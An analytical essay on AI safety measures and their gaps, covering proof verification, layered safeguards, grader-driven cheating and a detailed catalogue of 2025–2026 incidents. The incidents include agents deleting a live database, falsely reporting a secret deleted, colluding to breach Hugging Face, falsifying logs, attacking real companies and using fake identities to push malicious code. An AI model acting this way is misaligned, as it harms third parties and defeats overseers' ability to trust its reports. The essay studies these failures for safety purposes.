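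Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. A wrong plus or minus sign had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two depended on that work. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. A faulty safety result could spread in the same way if later research built on it before anyone noticed the mistake.

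Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He is more worried about the proofs without Lean versions, and thinks some of them will contain errors, possibly serious ones. People have to check these proofs themselves, and some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help reviewers estimate the base rate, b in the formula, which they can't do from a selection of apparent successes.

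OpenAI had already seen how hard it is to judge a proof without a formal check. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), it released a model's attempts at ten research problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five were probably correct, but one that the company had been confident about was wrong.

A Lean check confirms only that a conclusion follows from its premises. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and that the result is new. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results, each with a formal proof, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Scientific American reports experts' complaints that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without properly citing them. An OpenAI manager had made a more basic mistake in October 2025, when he announced that GPT-5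 had solved ten open problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found solutions in existing papers. Lean could not have caught this mistake, because it does not check whether a proof is new.

### Claims that nobody can prove

Few claims about AI safety can be checked by having a computer verify a proof. A computer could verify a proof that a storage program never deletes a file without first copying it, but not that an agent will never mislead its owner, because nobody has defined "mislead" precisely enough to cover every report the agent might write. Researchers have to evaluate claims like that with benchmarks, experiments and argument.

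Carlsmith proposes starting with research that experiments can test. Automated researchers could do much of it, including developing better ways to check AI systems, such as tools for reading a model's internal workings. People could then use those methods on the conceptual research that is hardest to judge. He also takes some comfort that companies have a commercial reason to solve these problems, since they face similar ones in automating biology and other sciences. But he concedes that the solutions may arrive too late.

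A reader replying to Carlsmith's essay on LessWrong was less hopeful, arguing that companies can measure progress in capability by objective results such as revenue but must rely on fallible human judgement to decide whether a system is aligned. If so, capability research may be easier to automate than safety research, whatever effort goes into safety. Chen and colleagues warn that safety research could slow down as systems take on longer jobs. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour to train, but some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

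Chen's results support the first part of Carlsmith's plan, since the agents made real progress once they had good tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents would have had nothing to aim at if a fault had no benchmark. Once the storage company has a test that detects altered reports, it could reasonably ask an automated researcher to make them less common. The company would still need people to think of the faults that its tests don't yet cover.

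## Why do safety measures leave gaps, and can a partial measure do harm?

A company that wants to stop its storage agent from deleting live databases can train the agent differently, give it written rules, make it ask before deleting, filter its commands, block its access to some servers, score its results automatically, or have a person check its work. Each measure acts at one point in the job and relies on limited information, so it will miss a failure that happens at another point or that the information doesn't reveal.

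### What each kind of measure misses

**Training** changes the agent itself, so it can affect behaviour that no rule covers. It works best in situations similar to the training examples. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The two organisations trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warns that the models may have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests.

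**Written instructions** can include rules that apply to only one workplace, such as which folders a team still needs. They don't cover anything their author forgot to mention, and they work only if the model follows them. They can also lose their effect during a long job, when the agent's software replaces the record of the agent's work with a summary to save space (compaction). ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model altered its own summaries to "disregard its normal constraints". OpenAI found 27 instances of this.

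**Permission prompts** make an agent ask before it takes certain actions. Designers have to decide which actions need approval, and the user has to understand what the agent is asking. The prompt "Delete 14 old copies?" is little help to a manager who doesn't know that one of them is live.

Filters check text or commands for signs of harm. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, points out that earlier filters mainly judged the final output of a conversation, while an agent may do something unsafe halfway through and still finish with a harmless answer. A filter that checks each action separately can also miss a harmful combination. Copying customers' addresses into a report may be routine, and so may posting a report online, but an agent that does both has published the addresses. After problems with a long-running internal model, OpenAI concluded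 that safeguards must assess the outcome a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed.

**Isolation** limits what an agent can reach, whatever the agent is trying to do, but only if people set it up correctly. OpenAI reports that a testing firm, Irregular, mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and a model broke into a real website that it took for part of the simulation. Isolation also can't protect anything an agent needs for its job, such as the company's live servers, which the storage agent has to reach.

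**Automated graders** can score far more work than people could read, but their scores depend only on the information their designers give them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the research institute MIRI, describes most scores as proxies. For example, passing a set of tests is used as a sign that code works, but a model may learn to pass the tests without writing working code.

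Human review can catch a failure that nobody anticipated. However, it often happens after the agent has already acted, for example by deleting a database, and the reviewer may see only the agent's own report of what it did.

### Refusing harmful requests and keeping to limits

In *ASTRA*, Hazan, Mathov and colleagues (2025) at the financial software company Intuit tested whether a model that does well on one kind of safety test is safe in general. They simulated ten agents, including a coding assistant, a travel agent and a delivery drone, with 37 tools and 53 rules between them. A rule might forbid emailing anyone outside the company or limit how far a robot could extend its arm.

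The team ran the agents on 13 open models with one to eight billion parameters. For each agent, they wrote 14 improper requests and scored each model on the share of violations it avoided. The violations included breaking a rule, misusing a tool, obeying instructions hidden in a tool's output, and revealing confidential instructions. The tools gave controlled responses, so outside faults could not affect the results. The team also measured how well each model followed custom rules in ordinary chat and how often it resisted requests for generally harmful content.

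| Model | Kept to its limits as an agent | Resisted harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cogito 8B | 89% | 45% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 88% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 92% |
| Hermes 3 3B | 24% | 16% |

How well a model resisted harmful requests did not predict how well it kept to limits. The correlation between the two was −0.38, on a scale from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to 1 (they always rise together). Following rules in chat was a better but imperfect predictor, with a correlation of 0.67. Model size was also a poor predictor, as the two-billion-parameter Granite model kept to limits much better than the largest Llama.

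Hazan and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of safety might conflict. The evidence is weak, because the negative correlation comes entirely from the three Llama models. Among the other ten models, the published scores correlate positively, at about 0.65. Hazan said in Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways* that the abilities are not inherently contradictory, and that some models were poor at both.

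These models are also far smaller than the ones behind the leading agents. The study included only one legitimate request for each scenario, so it is little help in judging whether the models that kept to their limits were still useful. It still gives a company good reason to test an agent on the rules of its own workplace instead of relying on a general safety score.

### Layers that fail together

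Since every measure has gaps, developers usually combine several. Safety engineers compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up.

Suppose a company has three layers of protection, each of which misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the layers fail independently, all three will miss the same action only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose that one shared cause defeats every layer in 5% of cases. Then:

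chance that every layer misses = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

Here c is the share of cases with the shared cause, n is the number of layers, and q is the share of the remaining cases that each layer misses. If c is 5% and each layer misses 10% of all cases, q is about 5.3%.

| Number of layers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared cause in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
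| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

With three layers, the shared cause makes a complete failure 50 times as likely. A fourth layer with the same weakness would add almost no protection. A much worse fourth layer, which misses half of all dangerous actions but is unaffected by the shared cause, would cut the rate of complete failure from 5% to 2.5%. The company has to test the layers together, because each one tested alone would miss 10% in either column and the problem would not show.

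Several safeguards can be missing for the same mundane reason. OpenAI states in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach that the models involved had none of the cyber safeguards, system prompts or automatic review that it uses in its products. All three were missing because the models were in a test setting.

The calculation also treats dangerous actions as random, but an agent can keep trying different approaches after each refusal. If independent layers together let through 0.1% of attempts, an agent that makes 1,000 different attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The software engineering researcher Chetan Arora, quoted in The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites*, thinks most monitoring is designed to detect big, obvious spikes when it should detect agents that persist after a refusal. According to Rogero, models may also cheat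 more severely when they can't take an easier path.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven methods of making AI systems pursue what people want, looking for shared causes of failure. Three are forms of training developers can add fairly cheaply: learning from people's ratings, learning from another model's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. "Yes" in the table means that Dung and Mai think the condition could defeat the method.

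| Condition | Human ratings | AI ratings | Weaker supervisor | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model pretends to share its developers' aims | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
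| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three methods that need few resources share almost all their weaknesses. For example, if checking whether a database is an old copy is as hard as the storage agent's own work, any rater, human or model, may reward whatever sounds convincing.

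The last two methods avoid more of these conditions but reduce performance much more. One would build an AI system that explains the world without acting in it, and the other needs people to break down every hard task into easier ones. Dung and Mai doubt that companies in a race would accept that loss.

Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and it rests mostly on argument rather than experiments. It is also inconsistent in places. Their table lists no problem with deception or collusion for the method of breaking down tasks, but they warn in the text that both may occur. They left out monitoring and testing, though they consider both promising additional layers because these work so differently from training. A company that already trains its agent on people's ratings would probably gain more from restricting the agent's permissions than from collecting more ratings.

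### When users relax

A safety measure that works as designed can still do harm if it makes people less careful. Bengio and colleagues report that people who already think well of AI are less likely to correct its mistakes, and a visible safeguard could have a similar effect.

In September 2026, Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the tech reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer his pickup address. According to Mint, Robb later realised that he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission. He had thought Muse would still ask him to approve offers. Meta said that Muse had not breached any privacy controls and that the company would make the prompt clearer.

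Muse ran on its own secure virtual machine, a separate system controlled its internet access, and it kept a record of its actions. These other protections could not establish whether Robb wanted to sell for $600. Only he knew that, and choosing "Always" removed the step where Muse would have asked him. This is one person's account, and Robb seems to have misunderstood the setting rather than been careless, but either way he was relying on a check that no longer existed.

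Simple arithmetic shows how much carelessness it takes to cancel out a measure's benefit. Suppose the storage agent lists five live databases for deletion each year, and a manager who reads the lists carefully catches four of them. One gets deleted. The company then adds a filter that catches half the errors, and the manager relaxes and catches only 40% of the rest. Now 1.5 databases a year get deleted, on average, so the filter has made things worse. In general, a measure does harm in this way when:

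measure's miss rate × relaxed user's miss rate > careful user's miss rate

A better filter could reduce losses even if the manager stopped checking altogether. If it missed only 10% of errors, the company would lose one database every two years, half as many as before. Weak measures are therefore the most likely to do harm through complacency. But a strong measure can also do harm if the company responds by giving the agent more work. With ten times as many deletions to make and nobody checking them, the agent would destroy five databases a year despite the better filter.

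### When a grader rewards what it misses

If a grader doesn't detect that an agent broke the rules to get an answer, the grade may train the agent to break them again.

Financiarul, a Romanian news site, reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without authorisation. The government site had initially blocked its request, and its notes included doubts about the ethics of its actions at several stages. Another AI model graded the answers, marking some right and others wrong, but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access.

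Bengio had proposed a more general version of this problem in an essay of 11 September. He hypothesised that graders had rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating and unauthorised access, and that this made the Hugging Face breach more likely.

Suppose an agent finds the right answer 30% of the time by permitted means and 80% of the time by breaking into a website. If the grader catches half the break-ins and gives them zero, breaking in earns 0.4 points on average, compared with 0.3 for staying within the rules. The grader would have to catch more than 62.5% of break-ins before staying within the rules scored higher. If it also deducted a point for each break-in it caught, catching 28% would be enough.

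Even a high detection rate may not last. If a grader recognises nine kinds of cheating out of ten, training will discourage those nine and reward the tenth. The agent will then cheat mostly in the way the grader can't detect.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments with a similar mechanism. In some, models discovered an exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and then used the exploit more. Almost all the exploitative behaviours arose spontaneously. These experiments show that the process Bengio describes can happen, but they don't show that it led to the Hugging Face breach.

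The hospital-bed case supports the first step of his hypothesis, since a grader gave some credit without reliably detecting the misconduct. It doesn't establish that this credit changed how any model behaved later. To test that, OpenAI could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that sees only the answers and the other with a grader that also sees every action, and compare how often each copy exceeds its permissions.

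A grader with access to more information is still a model and has its own faults. Financiarul reports that on 6 October 2026, the model responsible for automated checking tried to upload fraudulent reports of an evaluation's results.

### When training against one fault causes another

Safety training can also have side effects. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a training run on 17 October 2026 in which an internal OpenAI research model, working as an agent, was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. The agent's software compacted its record of the job into an accurate summary that still described the fitness document. The agent nevertheless began looking for a script about vehicle costs, which nobody had mentioned, and then prepared scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address. In its reasoning,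 it called the recipient "attacker".

The agent noticed that its original task was unrelated to email, but attributed this to a quirk of the test environment. It never delivered the document, and the scripts never ran. OpenAI's automated monitoring found the scripts. OpenAI also found eight similar cases in the same training run.

OpenAI was uncertain of the cause, but in its report of 18 November it suggested that the behaviour "might be rooted in interventions involved in training models to resist prompt injections", as quoted by Hindustan Times. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. One possibility is that a model trained on many examples of such attacks also learns to produce them.

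OpenAI removed one set of this training data, but Cornelißen reports that the data can't be the only cause, because models trained without it behaved similarly. Anthropic has also described Claude Opus 5.5 spontaneously generating prompt injections. OpenAI does not consider this proof of a common cause.

There is better evidence that narrow training can have wide effects. Dung and Mai cite experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on many unrelated subjects. The researchers had trained those models to do something undesirable, but training against a fault might have side effects too. To explain the ASTRA results, Hazan suggested that models trained heavily for one kind of safety lose some of another, though he called this "only an assumption". Developers can look for such losses by repeating all their safety tests after each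 round of training, including tests of faults that the training didn't target.

### When partial protection still beats none

Most partial measures probably do more good than harm. A model that acts covertly in 0.4% of tests is much safer than one that does so in 13%, even if some of the improvement comes from the model recognising the tests. OpenAI also reports that it built tests from its long-running model's real failures, and that improving results on them led to safer behaviour in later use. Its monitoring also caught the email scripts before they could do any damage.

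The evidence that safety measures can do harm consists mainly of individual incidents. According to ITPro, OpenAI warned that its reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. We also can't use them to estimate how often a safety measure makes things worse. The evidence that safety measures help includes measured results, but many of these come from the companies that designed the measures.

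Whether a partial measure does harm depends largely on how people use it. Suppose a checking program catches nine out of ten kinds of unauthorised action. If a company uses it only to block a finished agent's actions, it will stop those nine kinds, and the tenth will be no more common than before unless the agent looks for a way round. Using the program as a grader in training, however, may teach the agent to prefer the tenth kind. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmark.

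The claim that partial protection beats none also assumes that the agent would have had the same job without the protection. This is often true, because many companies will use agents whatever safeguards are available, and in those cases almost any filter is an improvement. But if a company gives its agent access to live databases only because it has a filter, the filter has exposed those databases to a new risk. Robb might never have let Muse negotiate for him if he hadn't expected it to check with him first.

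## What has happened when such systems acted outside their limits?

Since July 2025, AI agents have deleted a customer's database, broken into several companies and tried to trick strangers into approving harmful code, all without anyone asking them to. The six main cases range from one agent's false report about an email to an attack by about 700 agents. At least four of the six happened during tests or research, where people deliberately gave the agents more freedom than most customers would.

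### A deleted database and a surviving secret

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He wrote in public posts that he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

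When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after a database query came back empty. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the trigger is plausible, because an agent may infer from an empty result that the database is broken or contains nothing worth keeping.

The code freeze was only an instruction. Replit did not yet keep its agent's development work separate from customers' live databases, so the data was safe only as long as the agent obeyed. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything.

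False reports also came up repeatedly in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study conducted in early 2026. It set up six agents as long-running personal assistants, each with its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could use any tool and rewrite their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers dealt with them as ordinary users or tried to make them fail.

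In one case, an agent had to delete confidential information in an email but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its entire email client without properly checking whether the information was gone. Researchers found that agents reported deleting secrets when the data was still accessible. This agent seems to have treated losing its own access to the message as deleting it. Nobody had set up a separate check on such reports. The agent could no longer use its email, and anyone who trusted its report would have believed the secret was gone when other people could still find it.

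Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 on a six-level scale of autonomy. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a job, but can't reliably recognise when a job is beyond it and hand over to a person. When the delete tool was missing, the agent needed to do both. The agents did refuse some improper requests, including one to help forge the sender of an email. The researchers were looking for failures, and one example was enough for their purpose, so the study shows which failures can happen but gives little evidence of how often they do.

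The team also warns that words such as "believed" are shorthand for what an agent did and reported. This caution also applies to the other cases, where most evidence of what an agent inferred comes from its logged reasoning.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each agent gets software with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

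According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. They also reached the internet and began looking for help with their tasks on other companies' systems. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents later attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

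*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

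One agent became a coordinator and handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would help the group. But agents also duplicated and disrupted one another's work, and some ignored requests to pause.

The agents were pursuing a score but were wrong about how to get it. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But some had read the benchmark's published paper and code, and concluded that a grader would inspect their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. Agents that already had the right answer carried on for days, looking for a way to pass this check, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not make.

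OpenAI says attempts to look up solutions online were a main cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). He thought it was mapping out what it could do, fairly cautiously. His view fits both explanations, but an intruder that is careful not to break things can still take private data.

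Many agents recognised that they had no permission. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but that it served the goal. Another hesitated over a similar doubt until a third agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. One agent judged the activity malicious and decided to avoid it, but of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

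Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the alterations they found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning they saw was about fooling the automated grader rather than people. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the altered entries that Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

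Several safety measures failed together. The isolation had undiscovered flaws, and OpenAI had left out its usual product safeguards so that it could measure the models' full ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. In June, for example, responders traced a monitoring alert to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

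After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI designed both checks with hindsight, but they suggest that ordinary safeguards would have made a large difference.

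### Real companies mistaken for a simulation

Anthropic's models also entered other organisations' systems during hacking tests in 2026. Their test environments had an internet connection that Anthropic did not know about, so the models did not have to break out.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three models that each had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a flag. In the prompt, each model was told that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but was given no limits on where it could look. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular.

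Claude Opus 4.7 was targeting a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one. It obtained login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. This happened in four runs. In all four, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

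Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. It tried to obtain money for a phone number so that it could open an account. Anthropic thinks that a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realized that the registry was real. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

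An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then noticed that the machine was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

The models had their usual safety training but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products, which the company says would have blocked the behaviour. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests or watched the logs during them. Anthropic concedes that either precaution could have helped, and that a prompt stating which systems were out of bounds would probably have prevented the incidents.

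### Strangers asked to approve harmful code

Sol's two unauthorised actions during an attack on a simulated network, described earlier, happened in a larger test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to see what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker.

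In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent people files and messages meant to make them or their AI coding tools run harmful code. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

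AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules. In other runs, it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside its limits. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed.

The developers' filters were off, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. The fake identities did not work. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but warns that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

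### Medicare and a German wiki

An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent crossed a limit, because OpenAI had no authority to let it into another organisation's private files, whatever its task was. Why it did so is harder to judge, because the answer depends on what its instructions covered, whether the portal had blocked it first, and whether it understood that the files were private.

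Another incident suggests that the Hugging Face attack was not a one-off. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier that year, and that the events closely resembled the lead-up to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Disclosures continued into the autumn, and in November OpenAI described scripts for secretly copying email.

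### What caused the incidents?

Anthropic mainly blames misconfiguration. It describes its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were following instructions and had misidentified their environment. The mistake was arguably reasonable, since tests of this kind often include realistic details.

Misconfiguration is a convincing explanation for the research model, which stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, because although the open connection explains how that model reached a real company, the model continued after acknowledging in its reasoning that the company was real. Mythos 5 is between the two, because it noticed the right question but then reasoned its way to the convenient answer. Anthropic agrees that its behaviour fell short and plans more training on this. Misconfiguration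 explains even less at AISI, because the institute opened the connection deliberately.

Impossible tasks are another likely cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. We can use these figures to compare how likely each kind of task was to come up:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a task that some model had solved. Part of this gap may come from the time agents spent on harder tasks, since OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. In AISI's runs, however, some agents broke the rules even when a legitimate solution was available.

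Ordinary work contains impossible tasks too. In May 2026, two months before the attack, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. A human assistant would have reported that the links didn't work, but the agent spent a long time looking for a solution and tried to compromise the internal service that agents later used as a message board.

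Bengio offers another explanation, that training rewarded the behaviour. The hospital-bed case left open whether a grader's mistakes change how a model behaves later, and OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack comes closer to showing that they do. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, which its interface could not set. It took control of the whole machine to change the time, and training rewarded that as well.

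OpenAI found that complex cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It thinks the communication began when models trained to work in teams carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

We would expect the behaviour to increase during training if rewards were teaching it, but a more capable model might also cheat more because it can find more ways to do so. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained under a stricter grader, and the outside investigators could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. Neither Anthropic nor AISI has published similar evidence about the training of the models in their cases.

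The most worrying explanation is that the agents had goals their designers did not intend. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and set out to collect login details and access that might be useful to the group. One observed that it had "diverged" from its original challenge. Agents also took on goals from other agents, often without much suspicion.

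The experiments in which agents risked their own tasks are the hardest to explain as simple pursuit of a score, because an agent that cares only about its own result has no reason to sacrifice it. But many of the volunteers had seen a flag obtained by cheating and expected the imaginary check to fail them for it, so they thought they had little to lose. Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined the attack partly because they thought the research would be broadly useful, and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Training in teamwork could produce that inclination without anyone intending it to apply to a break-in.

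These explanations are mostly compatible. An open connection or a flaw in the isolation made it possible for agents to reach other people's systems, and an impossible task gave them a reason to try. Neither explains why an agent carried on after recognising that it had no permission. The best available explanation for that is training that rewarded results however the agent got them. The security news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The evidence that agents had a lasting goal beyond the task is much weaker, since even the most elaborate behaviour grew out of attempts to pass a test.

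### What the cases cannot show

None of the cases gives a failure rate for ordinary products. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all told their agents to hack something and had switched off safeguards that customers' agents normally have. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unusual permissions and encouraged people to attack them. Replit's agent was an ordinary product, but we can't tell from one customer's experience how many others used it without trouble.

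Rates from the tests also vary too much to apply to other settings. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. Both sets of runs included Mythos 5. The gap probably reflects differences in the tasks, the internet access and what each organisation counted, more than differences in how safe the models are.

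Even a tiny rate can matter when a company runs many agents at once. If each agent has a probability p of starting an unauthorised message board, and N agents work independently, then:

chance that at least one starts a board = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each agent independently has a one in 10,000 chance of acting outside its limits, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents will do so is 86%. At OpenAI, one agent's message board drew in more than a thousand others. A company that tested a few hundred agents separately could easily have seen nothing wrong.

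The cases also don't establish that newer models behave better. Only the most recent of the three Anthropic models stopped, which is encouraging, but the models faced different scenarios and the company warns against reading much into the pattern. It is also unclear how a model that believed its victims were part of a game would treat people it knew were real. Opus 4.7 and some of OpenAI's agents continued despite recognising that they had reached real systems, so a mistaken belief can't excuse every case. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether OpenAI's agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

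### Judgement, set-up or both

One way to sort the cases is to ask whether a competent, honest person with the same instructions and information might well have made the same mistake. If so, the operator's set-up was mainly at fault. If not, the system's judgement failed, and the set-up failed too if it left the system free to do serious damage.

By this standard, the false deletion report was mainly a failure of judgement, because a missing tool is an ordinary obstacle and a person would have mentioned it. The case of Anthropic's research model is the clearest failure of set-up. In most of the other cases, both judgement and set-up failed. For example, a human security tester would not have invented identities to deceive a volunteer programmer, but AISI had also left internet access open with nobody watching the test.

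| Case | Limit crossed | Gap in the safeguards | Consequence | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent | An order to change nothing | The agent could alter the live database | Data lost, then restored | Both |
| *Agents of Chaos* | A secret the agent was supposed to delete | Nobody checked its report | Secret still accessible, email disabled | Mainly judgement |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolation, and another company's systems | Flawed isolation, safeguards off, an alert that did not stop the run | Code run on 41 servers, private data taken | Both |
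| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | A real company's systems | Unnoticed internet connection, no live monitoring | Access to several hundred rows of data | Both |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | A public software registry | The same | Harmful code ran on 15 systems | Both |
| Anthropic's research model | A real company's application | The same | One application breached before the model stopped | Mainly set-up |
| AISI's tests | Deception of real people | Open internet, filters off, no live monitoring | Most serious attempts failed | Both |
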